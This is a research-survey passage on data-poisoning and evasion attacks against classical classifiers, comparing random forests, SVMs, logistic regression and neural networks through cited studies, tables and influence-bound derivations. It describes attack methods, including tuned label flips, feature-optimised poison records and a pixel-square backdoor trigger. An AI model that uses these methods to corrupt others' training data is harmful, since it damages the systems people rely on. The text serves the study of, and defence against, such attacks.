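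A random forest adds resampling and voting. Resampling keeps out little poison, because each tree usually trains on a sample as large as the training set, drawn with replacement, so a false record still reaches about 63% of the trees. Voting provides most of the protection, because scattered false labels spoil different groups in different trees, and the other trees outvote the ones that err on a given input. When Paracha and colleagues randomly flipped 15% of the labels in UNSW-NB15, a network-intrusion data set, a single tree lost 15.0 points of accuracy and a forest lost 8.5.

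Voting helps less if the attacker can make many trees err on the same inputs. Calzavara and colleagues extended Timber to forests by scoring each label flip on how much accuracy the whole forest loses. The attacker knew the training data and settings, and flipped 10% of the training labels. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the forest finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The last two columns show the score after each of two defences.

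| Data set | No attack | Timber | Timber, after relabelling by neighbours | Timber, with training on small subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine quality | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The first defence changes a label when most of the nearest records disagree with it. The second trains separate forests on subsets of 2.5% to 20% of the records and combines their votes, so each false label affects far fewer voters than in an ordinary forest. This defence fully repaired the damage on the breast cancer data but recovered little on Musk2. At a budget of 10%, about a tenth of the labels in every subset are false, which limits how much isolating individual records can help.

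These results show that label flips tuned to a forest can be very harmful, but they probably overstate the danger to a typical forest. Calzavara and colleagues used only 2 to 15 trees per forest and trained them without resampling, which leaves less variation between trees for voting to average out. They also flipped only positive labels. If a quarter of the records are positive, flipping 10% of all labels this way changes 40% of the positive ones.

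The attacker also did not need to understand trees to do much of the damage. On Musk2, an older attack that uses an entropy score to choose which labels to flip, and uses no knowledge of the learner, lowered F1 to 0.49, doing about four fifths as much damage as Timber. Calzavara and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random, but left this out of the comparison because it worked so poorly at these budgets.

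### Neural networks

A poisoned record affects a neural network by helping to adjust its weights during training. Demontis and colleagues suggested that large networks can fit scattered poisoned records as exceptions. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker has to distort the learned features or the decision boundary in many places, while the clean records counteract the distortion throughout training.

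The best poison for a neural network is also hard to calculate. Attackers can use a shortcut against logistic regression because its training objective has a single smooth minimum. A network's objective has many minima, and which one the network reaches depends on its starting weights and the order of the records. The attacker therefore has to trace a record's effect through the training run or use an approximation.

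Changing a single prediction is an easier goal. An attacker can slightly alter training images of one class until the network's features for them nearly match its features for a target image from another class. The altered images keep their correct labels. During training, the network learns to give that label to everything with those features, including the target. Few other predictions have to change, so most of the clean data doesn't counteract the attack.

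The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section fit this account. An ordinary network kept about six in seven of its correct predictions under an availability attack with 3% poison, while targeted attacks on single photographs of planes usually succeeded with 1%. But 1% of the training set is 500 images, far more than the two or three flips that can change a nearest-neighbour prediction. The attackers may not have needed all 500, so the comparison is only rough.

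### Random label flips across learners

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest after replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. They trained each learner on 8,000 images from MNIST and on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. At 20% on MNIST, logistic regression lost 7.05 points of accuracy and a forest of 100 trees lost 0.75, its largest loss at any of the three rates. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so the forest's loss amounts to 15 images and may be partly chance.

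Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) included nearest neighbours and a multilayer neural network among the classifiers they tested in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*. They used 216,352 Windows files and randomly flipped the same share of labels among malware and harmless files. The table shows, for both experiments, how many percentage points of test accuracy were lost with 20% of labels flipped.

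| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.1 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Linear SVM | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Random forest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| Single decision tree | not tested | not tested | 19.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | not tested | not tested | 15.3 |
| Neural network | not tested | not tested | gained 4.9 |

The forest lost little on the images but almost 11 points on the malware. The number of classes probably explains part of the gap. With ten classes, random false labels are spread over nine wrong labels, so where 80% of the records in a region still have the right label, each wrong label has only about 2%. With two classes, the other 20% all have the same wrong label. Results from ten-class image sets are therefore a poor guide to how well a forest would withstand random flips in a spam or malware filter.

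Some of the malware figures are hard to trust. Before any poisoning, the single tree classified 99.96% of the training files correctly but only 59.65% of the test files. Labelling every file as malware would have scored about 65% if the test files had the same mix as the full set. The neural network's test accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3% with 10% of labels flipped, then fell to 76.9% with 20%. This is better evidence of a poor starting model than of resistance to poisoning. Aryal and colleagues did little tuning and acknowledge that several models were overfitted. Nearest neighbours and logistic regression started from sound accuracies of 97.4% and 92.3%, so their losses are more informative.

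Paracha and colleagues compared six learners, including naive Bayes, and found the forest the most resilient and the single tree the worst affected. Their naive Bayes results are doubtful, however, because the attack success rates they list for naive Bayes and the SVM are identical in all 20 combinations of data set and flip rate. Two such different learners are unlikely to produce exactly the same results, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

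They also tabulate results from earlier work, including a 2022 comparison by Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar in which accuracy after poisoning was 74% for nearest neighbours, 69% for an SVM, 68% for a forest and 57% for naive Bayes. The table omits the accuracies before the attack and the share of labels flipped, so readers can't tell from it which learner lost the most accuracy. Its figures for Aryal and colleagues are also misleading, because they were measured on the training data. The table lists 96.5% for the forest after poisoning, but the forest's accuracy on test files was 72.8%.

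Khan and Abusaqer's second experiment shows that a classifier's resistance to random flips is little evidence that it will resist other attacks. They stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square on the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0. With 5% of the images altered, the forest labelled every stamped MNIST test image as a zero, and its accuracy on clean images did not fall. Logistic regression and the SVM assigned class 0 to more than 98% of the stamped images.

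Voting offers little protection here because many trees can learn the same label for the stamped images. The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so one split on a bright corner pixel separates the stamped images from almost all the others. The attacker needed to be able to alter both images and labels, but didn't need any knowledge of the learner.

### Flips chosen with a model

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares random label flips with flips chosen using a surrogate model. For the chosen flips, the attacker mislabels the records that the surrogate classifies most confidently. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels on MNIST reduced accuracy by 0.21 percentage points for a forest and 3.74 for logistic regression. With 10% chosen flips on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, the forest's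 accuracy fell from 76.81% to 63.13%.

The two forest results come from different data sets, so the choice of which labels to flip may not explain the whole difference. It is still plausible that flipping confidently classified records does more damage, because these records tend to resemble one another, and flipping them can produce a local majority of false labels that many trees learn. The preprint recommends linear models where label tampering is the main risk, but its results only weakly support this. On AG News, randomly flipping 10% of the labels was enough to lower logistic regression's score by 8.01 points and the linear SVM's by 7.63.

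Vasu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, tuning label flips to each of several learners. Their attack first fits boosted trees to the clean data and keeps a pool of records, most of which the trees fit well. It then chooses which labels to flip by comparing each record's error under the original and poisoned models, retrains the learner and repeats, keeping the most harmful set of flips. The table gives each learner's error with 30% of labels flipped, when the attacker tuned the flips on the same type of learner. LightGBM is an ensemble of boosted trees.

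| Data set | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 50.8% | 44.6% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Australian credit | 55.1% | 42.5% | 52.2% | 30.0% |
| Spambase | 45.8% | 42.6% | 42.3% | 29.0% |
| Banknotes | 53.2% | 30.5% | 59.2% | 29.8% |
| Skin | 43.9% | 30.4% | 52.1% | 30.1% |

LightGBM's apparent resistance to label flipping may be misleading, because Vasu and colleagues may have measured error on the same records they poisoned. Its errors are suspiciously close to the share of flipped labels. In a separate analysis of the Australian data, they flipped 207 labels, which is exactly 30% of all 690 records and would leave none for a separate test. If they tested on those records, a model that memorised every false label would have an error of exactly 30%, however it performed on new inputs. The same doubt applies to nearest neighbours on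 the banknote and skin data, but not on their artificial data, where they used separate test records.

Naive Bayes had errors of more than 50% on three data sets, which memorised labels can't explain, since only 30% of the labels were false. Tuned flips can evidently do it great harm, even though random flips leave its average evidence favouring the correct class. But on the wine data its error was 12.3%, the lowest in the table. How hard it is to attack seems to depend heavily on the data, and a budget of 30% is too large to show how few flips would have been enough.

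### The smallest change that evades a tree ensemble

Most evasion attacks find an input that works but not necessarily the nearest one, so they give only an upper bound on the distance an attacker must move the input. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents a way to compute the exact minimum distance for forests and boosted trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold in a tree becomes a yes-or-no variable. The values of these variables must be consistent with a single input and must change the ensemble's overall prediction. Among the inputs that meet both conditions, the solver picks the one closest to the original. The attacker needs no gradient or surrogate but must know every tree. Kantchelian and colleagues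 also built a faster method, which calculates how changing individual features would change the ensemble's output but doesn't guarantee the smallest distance.

"Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers" reports that random forests and boosted trees were both "extremely susceptible" to evasion on a digit recognition task. Adding evading inputs to the training data in every round of boosting made the boosted trees harder to evade without lowering their accuracy. How hard a tree ensemble is to evade therefore depends on how the defender trains it as well as on its type.

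The 2026 preprint also tested evasion on MNIST, but its results don't establish which learner is easiest to evade. It attacked logistic regression and the SVM directly but used logistic regression as a surrogate to attack the forest. It also reports two accuracies, 55.60% and 78.03%, for the same multi-step attack on the SVM at the same budget.

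## Are support vector machines more expensive to attack?

Where researchers have attacked SVMs and logistic regression on the same data with the same budget, the two lost about the same amount of accuracy. Strong regularisation limits how much any single training record can affect an SVM, which is the argument for using one against poisoning. But logistic regression has much the same protection, and a weakly regularised SVM has little of it.

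### Why an SVM might resist poisoning

In its simplest form, without a constant term, a linear SVM picks the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − m)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the sum runs over the training records. A record's margin m is its score, w · x, multiplied by its label, which is 1 or −1. The margin is positive when the classifier classifies the record correctly. The term max(0, 1 − m) is the hinge loss. C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights, so a small C means strong regularisation.

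The hinge loss is zero for every record with a margin of 1 or more, so those records don't affect the boundary. An attacker who can only make small changes to the features of clean records therefore has few records worth changing.

Even the records that incur loss have limited influence. The vector w is a sum of records, each multiplied by its label and by a weight α between 0 and C. Biggio and colleagues explain that α equals C for a record inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and lies between 0 and C for a record exactly on the margin. A mislabelled record cannot get a weight above C, however large its loss.

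In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) showed that training a regularised SVM is a form of robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst change to the data within a set limit. Suppose an adversary may shift the features of the training records by a total distance of c. For fixed weights w, a shift of length d raises a record's hinge loss by at most d · ‖w‖. The total loss therefore rises by at most c · ‖w‖, and it can rise by exactly that much if the adversary applies the whole shift to one record that already incurs loss. Minimising the worst-case loss is then the same as minimising the hinge loss plus c · ‖w‖, which is the objective of an SVM with an unsquared penalty.

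That result doesn't settle the question for poisoning. In robust optimisation the shift comes after the learner has chosen its weights, whereas a poisoner changes the data before the learner fits it. The result also concerns shifts in features, and a label flip amounts to a large one. If the classifier has no constant term, flipping the label of x has the same effect as moving x to −x, a distance of 2‖x‖.

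Flipping a label can also move a record out of the flat part of the hinge loss. A record with a margin of 3 has no weight, but flipping its label gives it a margin of −3, and its weight can then rise to C.

### How far one record can move the weights

The cap on α suggests a limit on one record's effect, which can be derived exactly. Let w be the weights before the attack and w′ the weights after the attacker adds a record x and the SVM is retrained.

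1. At each solution, the slope of the training objective is zero. If G is the slope of the summed hinge loss on the original records, then w + C · G(w) = 0 and w′ + C · G(w′) + C · g · x = 0. The number g comes from the slope of the new record's loss and lies between −1 and 1.
2. Subtract the first equation from the second and take the dot product with w′ − w. This gives ‖w′ − w‖² + C · (G(w′) − G(w)) · (w′ − w) = −C · g · x · (w′ − w).
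3. The hinge loss is convex, so the second term on the left is never negative. The right-hand side is at most C · ‖x‖ · ‖w′ − w‖. Dividing by ‖w′ − w‖ leaves

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ C‖x‖

Flipping the label of a record x amounts to removing one record and adding another of the same length, so it moves the weights by at most 2C‖x‖. The score of a test input t therefore changes by at most 2C‖x‖‖t‖.

Suppose the test input and all the training records have length 1, and the SVM gives the input a score of 1.2. If C is 0.01, each flip changes the score by at most 0.02, so the attacker needs at least 60 flips to bring the score to zero. If C is 1, each flip can change the score by up to 2, so the bound guarantees only that the attacker needs at least one flip.

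This comparison overstates the benefit of a small C because it keeps the score at 1.2 in both cases. A defender who lowers C on the same data usually lowers the scores too. The bound also doesn't give the flips as a share of the training records. With C at 0.01 and records of length 1, a score of 1.2 requires at least 120 training records. Sixty flips would be half of those 120 records, but 0.12% of a training set of 50,000.

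The bound fails for most SVMs because they also have a constant term, which the usual penalty doesn't cover. For example, with 51 spam emails and 49 legitimate ones, all of length 1, and C at 0.0001, the weights can contribute at most 0.01 to any email's score, so the constant almost entirely determines the score. The constant is close to 1, so the filter labels every email as spam. If the attacker flips two of the spam labels, legitimate labels become the majority, the constant moves to about −1, and the filter labels every email as legitimate.

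A defender can restore the bound by penalising the constant too. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) do this in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* by treating the constant as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.

### Logistic and squared loss

The derivation uses only two facts about the hinge loss, that it is convex and that its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Logistic regression's loss has both properties. The squared loss, which ridge classifiers and least-squares SVMs use, is convex, but its slope is unbounded. The table compares the three losses, with the same penalty on w and the same C.

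| Loss | Formula | Slope at m = −3 | Slope at m = 0 | Slope at m = 3 | Limit on the effect of an added record | Limit on the effect of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | −1 | 0 | C‖x‖ | 2C‖x‖ |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | −0.95 | −0.5 | −0.05 | C‖x‖ | C‖x‖ |
| Squared | ½(1 − m)² | −4 | −1 | 2 | none that holds for all data | 2C‖x‖ |

Logistic regression therefore has a similar cap. In Moreira Costa and colleagues' equations, the fitted coefficients are again a weighted sum of the records, and each record's weight is strictly between 0 and 1 before it is multiplied by the equivalent of C. The main difference from the SVM is that the weight changes gradually, from near 1 for a badly mislabelled record to near 0 for one that the model confidently classifies correctly.

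For label flips, the logistic bound is tighter than the SVM's. A flip replaces ln(1 + e^(−m)) with ln(1 + e^m), which differs by exactly m, so it adds a term to the objective whose slope has length C‖x‖, half the SVM's limit. Reversing a score of 1.2 with C at 0.01 would take at least 120 flips. However, the logistic loss is only half as steep as the hinge loss near the boundary, which reduces this advantage. With strong regularisation, logistic regression's scores are about half as large as the SVM's, so the two guarantees are about equal.

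The squared loss also passes the test for label flips. Flipping a label changes the loss from ½(1 − m)² to ½(1 + m)², a difference of 2m, which gives the same limit as for the SVM. The squared loss fails the test when the attacker can add records, because a mislabelled record farther from the boundary has a larger error and so influences the classifier more.

A small example shows the difference. The training set has 100 records, each with a positive label and a single feature equal to 0.1, and C is 1. The attacker adds one record with a negative label. The table gives the learner's only weight before and after the attack.

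| Learner | No attack | Added record at 1 | Added record at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 10.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| Logistic regression | 4.01 | 3.24 | 0.43 |
| Least squares | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.19 |

Under the bound, a record at 1 should move the weight by at most 1. It moves the SVM's weight by exactly 1 and logistic regression's by 0.77, but it moves the least-squares weight by 2. The record at 5 removes half of the SVM's weight and about nine tenths or more of the other two models' weights. Keeping more of its weight could help the SVM when there are several features, because a feature that loses most of its weight has less influence relative to the others.

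In this example, however, all the weights are still positive, so none of the predictions has changed. All three weights reach zero when the added record is at 10, and a record beyond 10 makes them negative, which reverses the predictions. With one feature and no constant term, the three weights change sign at the same point for any data. When the weight is zero, every record has a margin of zero, so each loss has the same slope for every record. The sign of the fitted weight then depends only on whether the sum of label times feature value is positive or negative. An attacker who wants to reverse the classifier therefore needs an equally extreme record against all three learners.

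### Counting the flips exactly

The influence bound gives only a lower limit on the number of label flips an attacker needs, and the actual number may be much higher. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact number for a strongly regularised kernel SVM with no constant term.

They first show that every training record gets the full weight, α = C, whatever the labels, if the absolute values of each record's kernel similarities to all the training records, including itself, sum to at most 1/C. Under this condition, raising any α never worsens the objective of the SVM's training problem, so every α rises to the cap. With 1,000 records and similarities no greater than 1, a C of 0.001 is always small enough.

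The prediction for an input t then depends only on the sign of Σ y · K(x, t), where K(x, t) is the similarity between a training record and t. Each record makes a fixed contribution, which is positive if it supports the current prediction and negative otherwise. Flipping a supporting record's label reverses the sign of its contribution, which lowers the total by twice the contribution's size. To change the prediction, the attacker must therefore flip contributions that add up to more than half the total. Starting with the largest ones requires the fewest flips.

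Suppose the contributions are 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −2. They add up to 14, so the attacker must flip contributions worth more than 7 to reverse the prediction. Flipping the largest, 6, is not enough. Flipping the two largest, worth 10, changes the total to −6, so the attacker needs two flips.

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on C, because halving C halves both every contribution and the total. Once C is small enough for the formula to apply, lowering it further therefore doesn't make the attack any harder. The formula also applies only when no training record has a margin above 1, so the SVM doesn't use the flat part of the hinge loss. It then classifies an input by a vote among all the training records, in which the records most similar to the input count most.

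With very strong regularisation, other losses lead to nearly the same vote. Logistic regression gives every record about half the maximum weight, and least squares also weighs the records almost equally, so an attacker would have to flip about the same labels against all three. For kernel regression, the version of least squares that uses a kernel, Mohgaonkar and colleagues get an exact count of the flips needed at any level of regularisation, because its predictions are a fixed weighted sum of the labels. The attacker again flips the labels with the largest contributions first, but those contributions now depend on how similar the training records are to one another.

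Their experiments show that such models can be hard to attack by flipping labels. On CIFAR-10, using features learned from unlabelled images, a single SVM with a small C had certificates for some test images against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An earlier certificate for voting ensembles could not cover any image against more than 500 flips. When they split the CIFAR-10 data into ten groups and trained strongly regularised kernel regression on each, half of the correctly classified images were provably safe against 219 flips. Kernel regression uses the squared loss, so this kind of protection doesn't require the SVM's hinge loss.

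The certificates' exact count also applies to an infinitely wide neural network trained with the SVM's objective, because such a network behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. For a network of finite width, the count is only an approximation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a C small enough for the formula may not give the best accuracy on clean data, though they report that accuracy remains competitive.

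### Attacks on SVMs

Defenders usually choose C for accuracy, so it can be far above the values that give a useful guarantee. Mei and Zhu chose it by cross-validation, testing each value on held-out data, and got 1 for their SVM on the wine data. They had scaled each of the 11 features to a standard deviation of 1, so a typical record had a length of about 3.3. One label flip could then move the weights by up to 6.6, even without a constant term.

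Biggio, Nelson and Laskov designed an attack on SVMs in 2012, and Biggio and colleagues described it again in their 2014 chapter. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. They copy a record from the class they want to harm, flip its label and add it to the training set. They then move its features a small step in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on a separate validation set, update the SVM and repeat until the loss barely increases.

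The flat part of the hinge loss can stop this search. If the added record lands beyond the margin on the correct side for its new label, its weight is zero and small steps have no effect. Biggio and colleagues avoid this by starting from a record well inside the opposing class, where the false label guarantees a large loss.

They illustrate the attack with two artificial classes of 25 records each, centred 1.5 units either side of the origin. The added record could lie anywhere in a square from −4 to 4 on both features. Against a linear SVM, the search moved the record to a corner of the square, about 5.7 units from the origin, because the damage kept growing with distance. This is consistent with the factor ‖x‖ in the influence bound. Against an SVM with the curved RBF kernel, the search stopped inside the square rather than at its edge. Every record has length 1 in the RBF kernel's feature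 space, so the attacker gains no influence by moving a record farther away.

In a test on real data, they trained linear SVMs on pairs of handwritten digits, with C at 1 and only 100 training images, and added a single image. Tuning that image increased the error on both the validation and the test images. The added image was only about 1% of the training set, but one image can matter much more in so small a set than among thousands. They conclude that SVMs are vulnerable whether their boundaries are linear or curved. Xiao and colleagues developed ways to attack SVMs by flipping labels in 2012 and 2015, so the attacker doesn't need control over features.

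Strong regularisation also helped the linear SVM in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, but less than the direct attack suggested, because poison tuned on logistic regression did far more damage than the direct attack. Weaker methods can also overstate the effort an attack needs. Simpler methods reached the same weights as Mei and Zhu's optimised attacks, but took an effort of 515 instead of 370 on the SVM and 390 instead of 232 on logistic regression. Published effort figures therefore reflect only the best method the researchers tried.

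### Attacks on logistic regression and other linear classifiers

Recent work shows that logistic regression can also lose a lot of accuracy when a small amount of poisoned data is added. Moreira Costa and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 in eight data sets, then added poisoned records to each. They fixed the labels of these records in advance, half positive and half negative. The attacker knew all the training data but chose only the features of the added records. The table gives the average loss of test accuracy, in percentage points, over five random splits of each data set.

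| Data set | 5% added | 10% added | 20% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Stock market direction | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Glass fragments | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Brand choice | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Banknotes | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

With the same learner and penalty, 5% poison lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the breast cancer data and 26 points on Spambase. This supports the view that the damage depends heavily on the data. On the stock market data, the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, so poisoning had little accuracy to remove, and the result is not evidence of robustness.

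The influence bound gives no useful guarantee here. The penalty Moreira Costa and colleagues used corresponds to a C of 0.5, and with Spambase's 58 features, including the constant, an added record can be up to 7.6 units long. One record could move the weights by up to 3.8, and the attacker could add about 69 records at the 5% budget. They suggest that poisoned records with feature combinations unlike any in the clean data may have had a large influence, but they didn't test this. They also allowed combinations that might be impossible in a real email, such as the highest observed frequency of every word at once.

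They could not prove that their attacks were the best possible, so better ones may exist. They also did not attack an SVM, so it is unclear whether one would have lost less.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, limited the attacker to label flips but let them see the current model and choose new labels to flip in every training round. The model was a logistic regression, and the attacker was one of several parties supplying data during training. Flipping 0.1% of the labels per round lowered accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% kept accuracy at the level of random guessing.

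The method works because each flip has a simple effect on logistic regression. During training, a record changes the weights in proportion to its features times the gap between its label, 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. Flipping the label changes that gap by 1, whatever the model predicts. The attacker can therefore rank the records by how far their features point in the harmful direction and flip the ones at the top. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice in each round.

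For the same number of flips, the attacker did better by flipping a small share of many accessible records than by flipping most of a few, because a larger pool gives more choice. These budgets don't carry over to ordinary poisoning, where the attacker has to choose the flips once, before training. The loss in the analysis also has no penalty on large weights, so the influence bound doesn't apply to it.

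In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker must flip before some flat boundary fits all the labels and also gives a chosen test input the label the attacker wants. This number doesn't depend on the loss, so it is the same for SVMs and logistic regression, which choose from the same set of flat boundaries. In one example from a data set of handwritten digits, flipping two of the thousands of training labels was enough for such a boundary to label a zero as a four.

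Finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The strongly regularised SVM is easier because each record's contribution stays fixed when other labels change. Gupta and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they divide the data into small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the results. Across 15 data sets, the average number of flips was as low as 3% of the labels.

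That figure also includes any flips needed to make the data fit a flat boundary. If the best boundary already gets 3% of the clean labels wrong, the count is at least 3% before the attacker has gained anything. The figure is a true minimum only for learners that fit every training label. A regularised SVM or logistic regression can leave some training labels misclassified, so it might mislabel the test input after fewer flips. An attacker may also need more flips, because training won't necessarily produce a suitable boundary even when one exists.

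### The same goal for both learners

A fair comparison of how many records an attacker must add has to use the same data and the same attack goal for both learners. A method that Suya and others published in 2021 could provide such a comparison. According to Moreira Costa and colleagues, it adds records that steer a learner towards a chosen target model and gives a lower limit on how many records any attack would need to reach that target. Researchers could pick one target and compare the limits for an SVM and logistic regression. A smaller limit for one learner would show that it is easier to attack only if both started equally far from the target, since a learner that starts closer needs fewer added records to reach it.

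Suya and colleagues (2023) instead compared damage at a fixed budget, and the SVM lost slightly more accuracy than logistic regression on six of the seven data sets. The tests with random label flips on images, malware and news stories showed no clear winner.

The loss affects evasion only through the boundary it produces. If an attacker can change any feature, the shortest distance from an input x to a linear boundary through the origin is |w · x| / ‖w‖, whichever algorithm chose w. In the best case for an SVM, it separates its training data with no errors allowed and maximises the smallest of these distances. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, the linear SVM was much harder to evade than logistic regression when both were strongly regularised, but slightly easier when both were weakly regularised.

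An SVM is therefore safer than least squares when outsiders can add records with extreme feature values, provided that C is small, the defender limits the length of the records and the penalty covers the constant term. If the attacker can only flip labels, this advantage is no longer guaranteed. The same conditions give no comparable reason to prefer an SVM to logistic regression. At the values of C commonly chosen for accuracy, the influence bound may guarantee only that an attack needs at least one flip.

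## Do training-data attacks cross from one family to another?

Poisoned data affects a classifier only through training, and the victim may weigh the same records quite differently from the model the attack was tuned on. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) used five surrogate models to choose which labels to flip, then trained eight types of victim on the altered data. Flips tuned on linear models damaged most of the other types, while flips tuned on kernel SVMs often did little harm to other types. The results for nearest neighbours, and perhaps for decision trees, may reflect how the researchers measured accuracy more than how well the attacks transferred.

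### How the attacker chose the labels

Zhao and colleagues tested an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. The attacker sees the whole training set and may flip up to 30% of the labels, but doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm.

1. Reverse every training label and fit a linear classifier to the result. Its weights, w\*, are the ones that the attacker would like the surrogate to learn.
2. Give each record a random score between 0 and 1.
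3. Flip the labels of the records with the highest scores, within the budget, and retrain the surrogate. Call its new weights w.
4. Estimate how a change in each score would affect the cosine of the angle between w and w\*. Adjust the scores to raise the cosine, then return to step 3.

They ran each search 50 times and kept the best attack.

In step 4, Zhao and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating each record's weight α in the trained model as fixed, so changing the label of record x changes w in proportion to αx. But α also changes when the learner retrains, so the search may miss the best set of flips. With an SVM, a record beyond the margin has an α of zero, so the estimate gives the attacker no basis for raising or lowering its score. With logistic regression and the least-squares SVM, the estimate gives information about more of the data.

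Two of the surrogates were kernel SVMs, which the attacker handles by carrying out the same steps in the kernel's feature space. One used a polynomial kernel, which lets the model use products of features. The other used the RBF kernel, whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with a finite number of random sine and cosine features.

### Linear surrogates did better than kernel surrogates

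The table shows the victims' accuracy on the Australian credit data, which has 690 records and 14 features. Where the surrogate and the victim have the same name, the attack is white-box.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 40% | 55% | 42% | 63% | 49% | 68% | 70% | 39% |
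| Logistic regression | 55% | 53% | 48% | 59% | 49% | 69% | 70% | 33% |
| Least-squares SVM | 53% | 54% | 25% | 63% | 64% | 66% | 70% | 33% |
| Polynomial SVM | 67% | 68% | 55% | 53% | 52% | 62% | 70% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 82% | 78% | 69% | 67% | 55% | 64% | 70% | 48% |

Flips tuned on the linear SVM cut the RBF SVM's accuracy to 49%, while flips tuned on the RBF SVM itself cut it to 55%. The flips tuned on the RBF SVM left the linear SVM at 82% accuracy.

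Zhao and colleagues published the same kind of matrix for the Spambase and Skin data sets. They used 5,000 records from Skin, each with three features. The averages below leave out the white-box attacks.

| Surrogate and victim | Australian | Spambase | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model to another linear model | 51% | 50% | 55% |
| Linear model to kernel SVM | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| Kernel SVM to linear model | 70% | 78% | 82% |
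| Kernel SVM to the other kernel SVM | 60% | 79% | 84% |

The gap was widest on Skin. Label flips tuned on the RBF SVM reduced its accuracy to 38%, but the linear SVM trained on the same flipped labels still scored 94%, the polynomial SVM 91%, logistic regression 90% and the least-squares SVM 88%. An attacker who tested the flips only on the RBF SVM would have badly overestimated the harm to these four models.

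Some of the other failures came more from a weak attack than from poor transfer. On Spambase, flips tuned on the polynomial SVM left that model at 76% accuracy, while flips tuned on the linear models cut its accuracy to 62% or 63%. The search evidently failed to find good flips for the polynomial SVM, so there was little damage to transfer. A weak attack can't explain the RBF results on Skin, where the white-box attack worked very well.

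Among the linear models, the least-squares SVM was the best surrogate on Skin. Flips tuned on it reduced the linear SVM's accuracy to 46%, while flips tuned on the linear SVM itself reduced it to 56%. One possible reason is that the least-squares model gives the search information about nearly every record, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

Naive Bayes often lost more accuracy than the surrogate, the model the attacker had tuned the flips on. Its accuracy was lower than the surrogate's in 11 of 15 combinations of surrogate and data set, and equal in one more. For example, flips tuned on logistic regression left logistic regression with 48% accuracy on Spambase and naive Bayes with 33%. With two classes, reversing every prediction of a classifier with 33% accuracy would make it right 67% of the time, so the attack had done more than add noise.

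The matrices have no rows for clean data or random flips. Without a clean-data row, we can't tell how much accuracy the attack removed or how much of its effect carried over to other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues compared their chosen flips with random ones only on an SVM that the attacker knew, and the chosen flips did much more damage. On W8a, a data set of 10,000 records, flipping 30% of the labels lowered that SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%.

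The surrogate and the victim also trained on the same records, and the algorithm was the only thing the attacker didn't know. An outsider would usually have to collect different data, which can weaken an attack considerably, as Djilani and colleagues found for evasion attacks.

### Why the direction of transfer might matter

In a two-dimensional example with 100 records, Zhao and colleagues found that the attack mostly flipped records far from the centre of the data and picked similar records for all five models. Extreme records have a large effect on any learner that adds up or averages feature values, but may have less effect on one that treats each region of the data separately.

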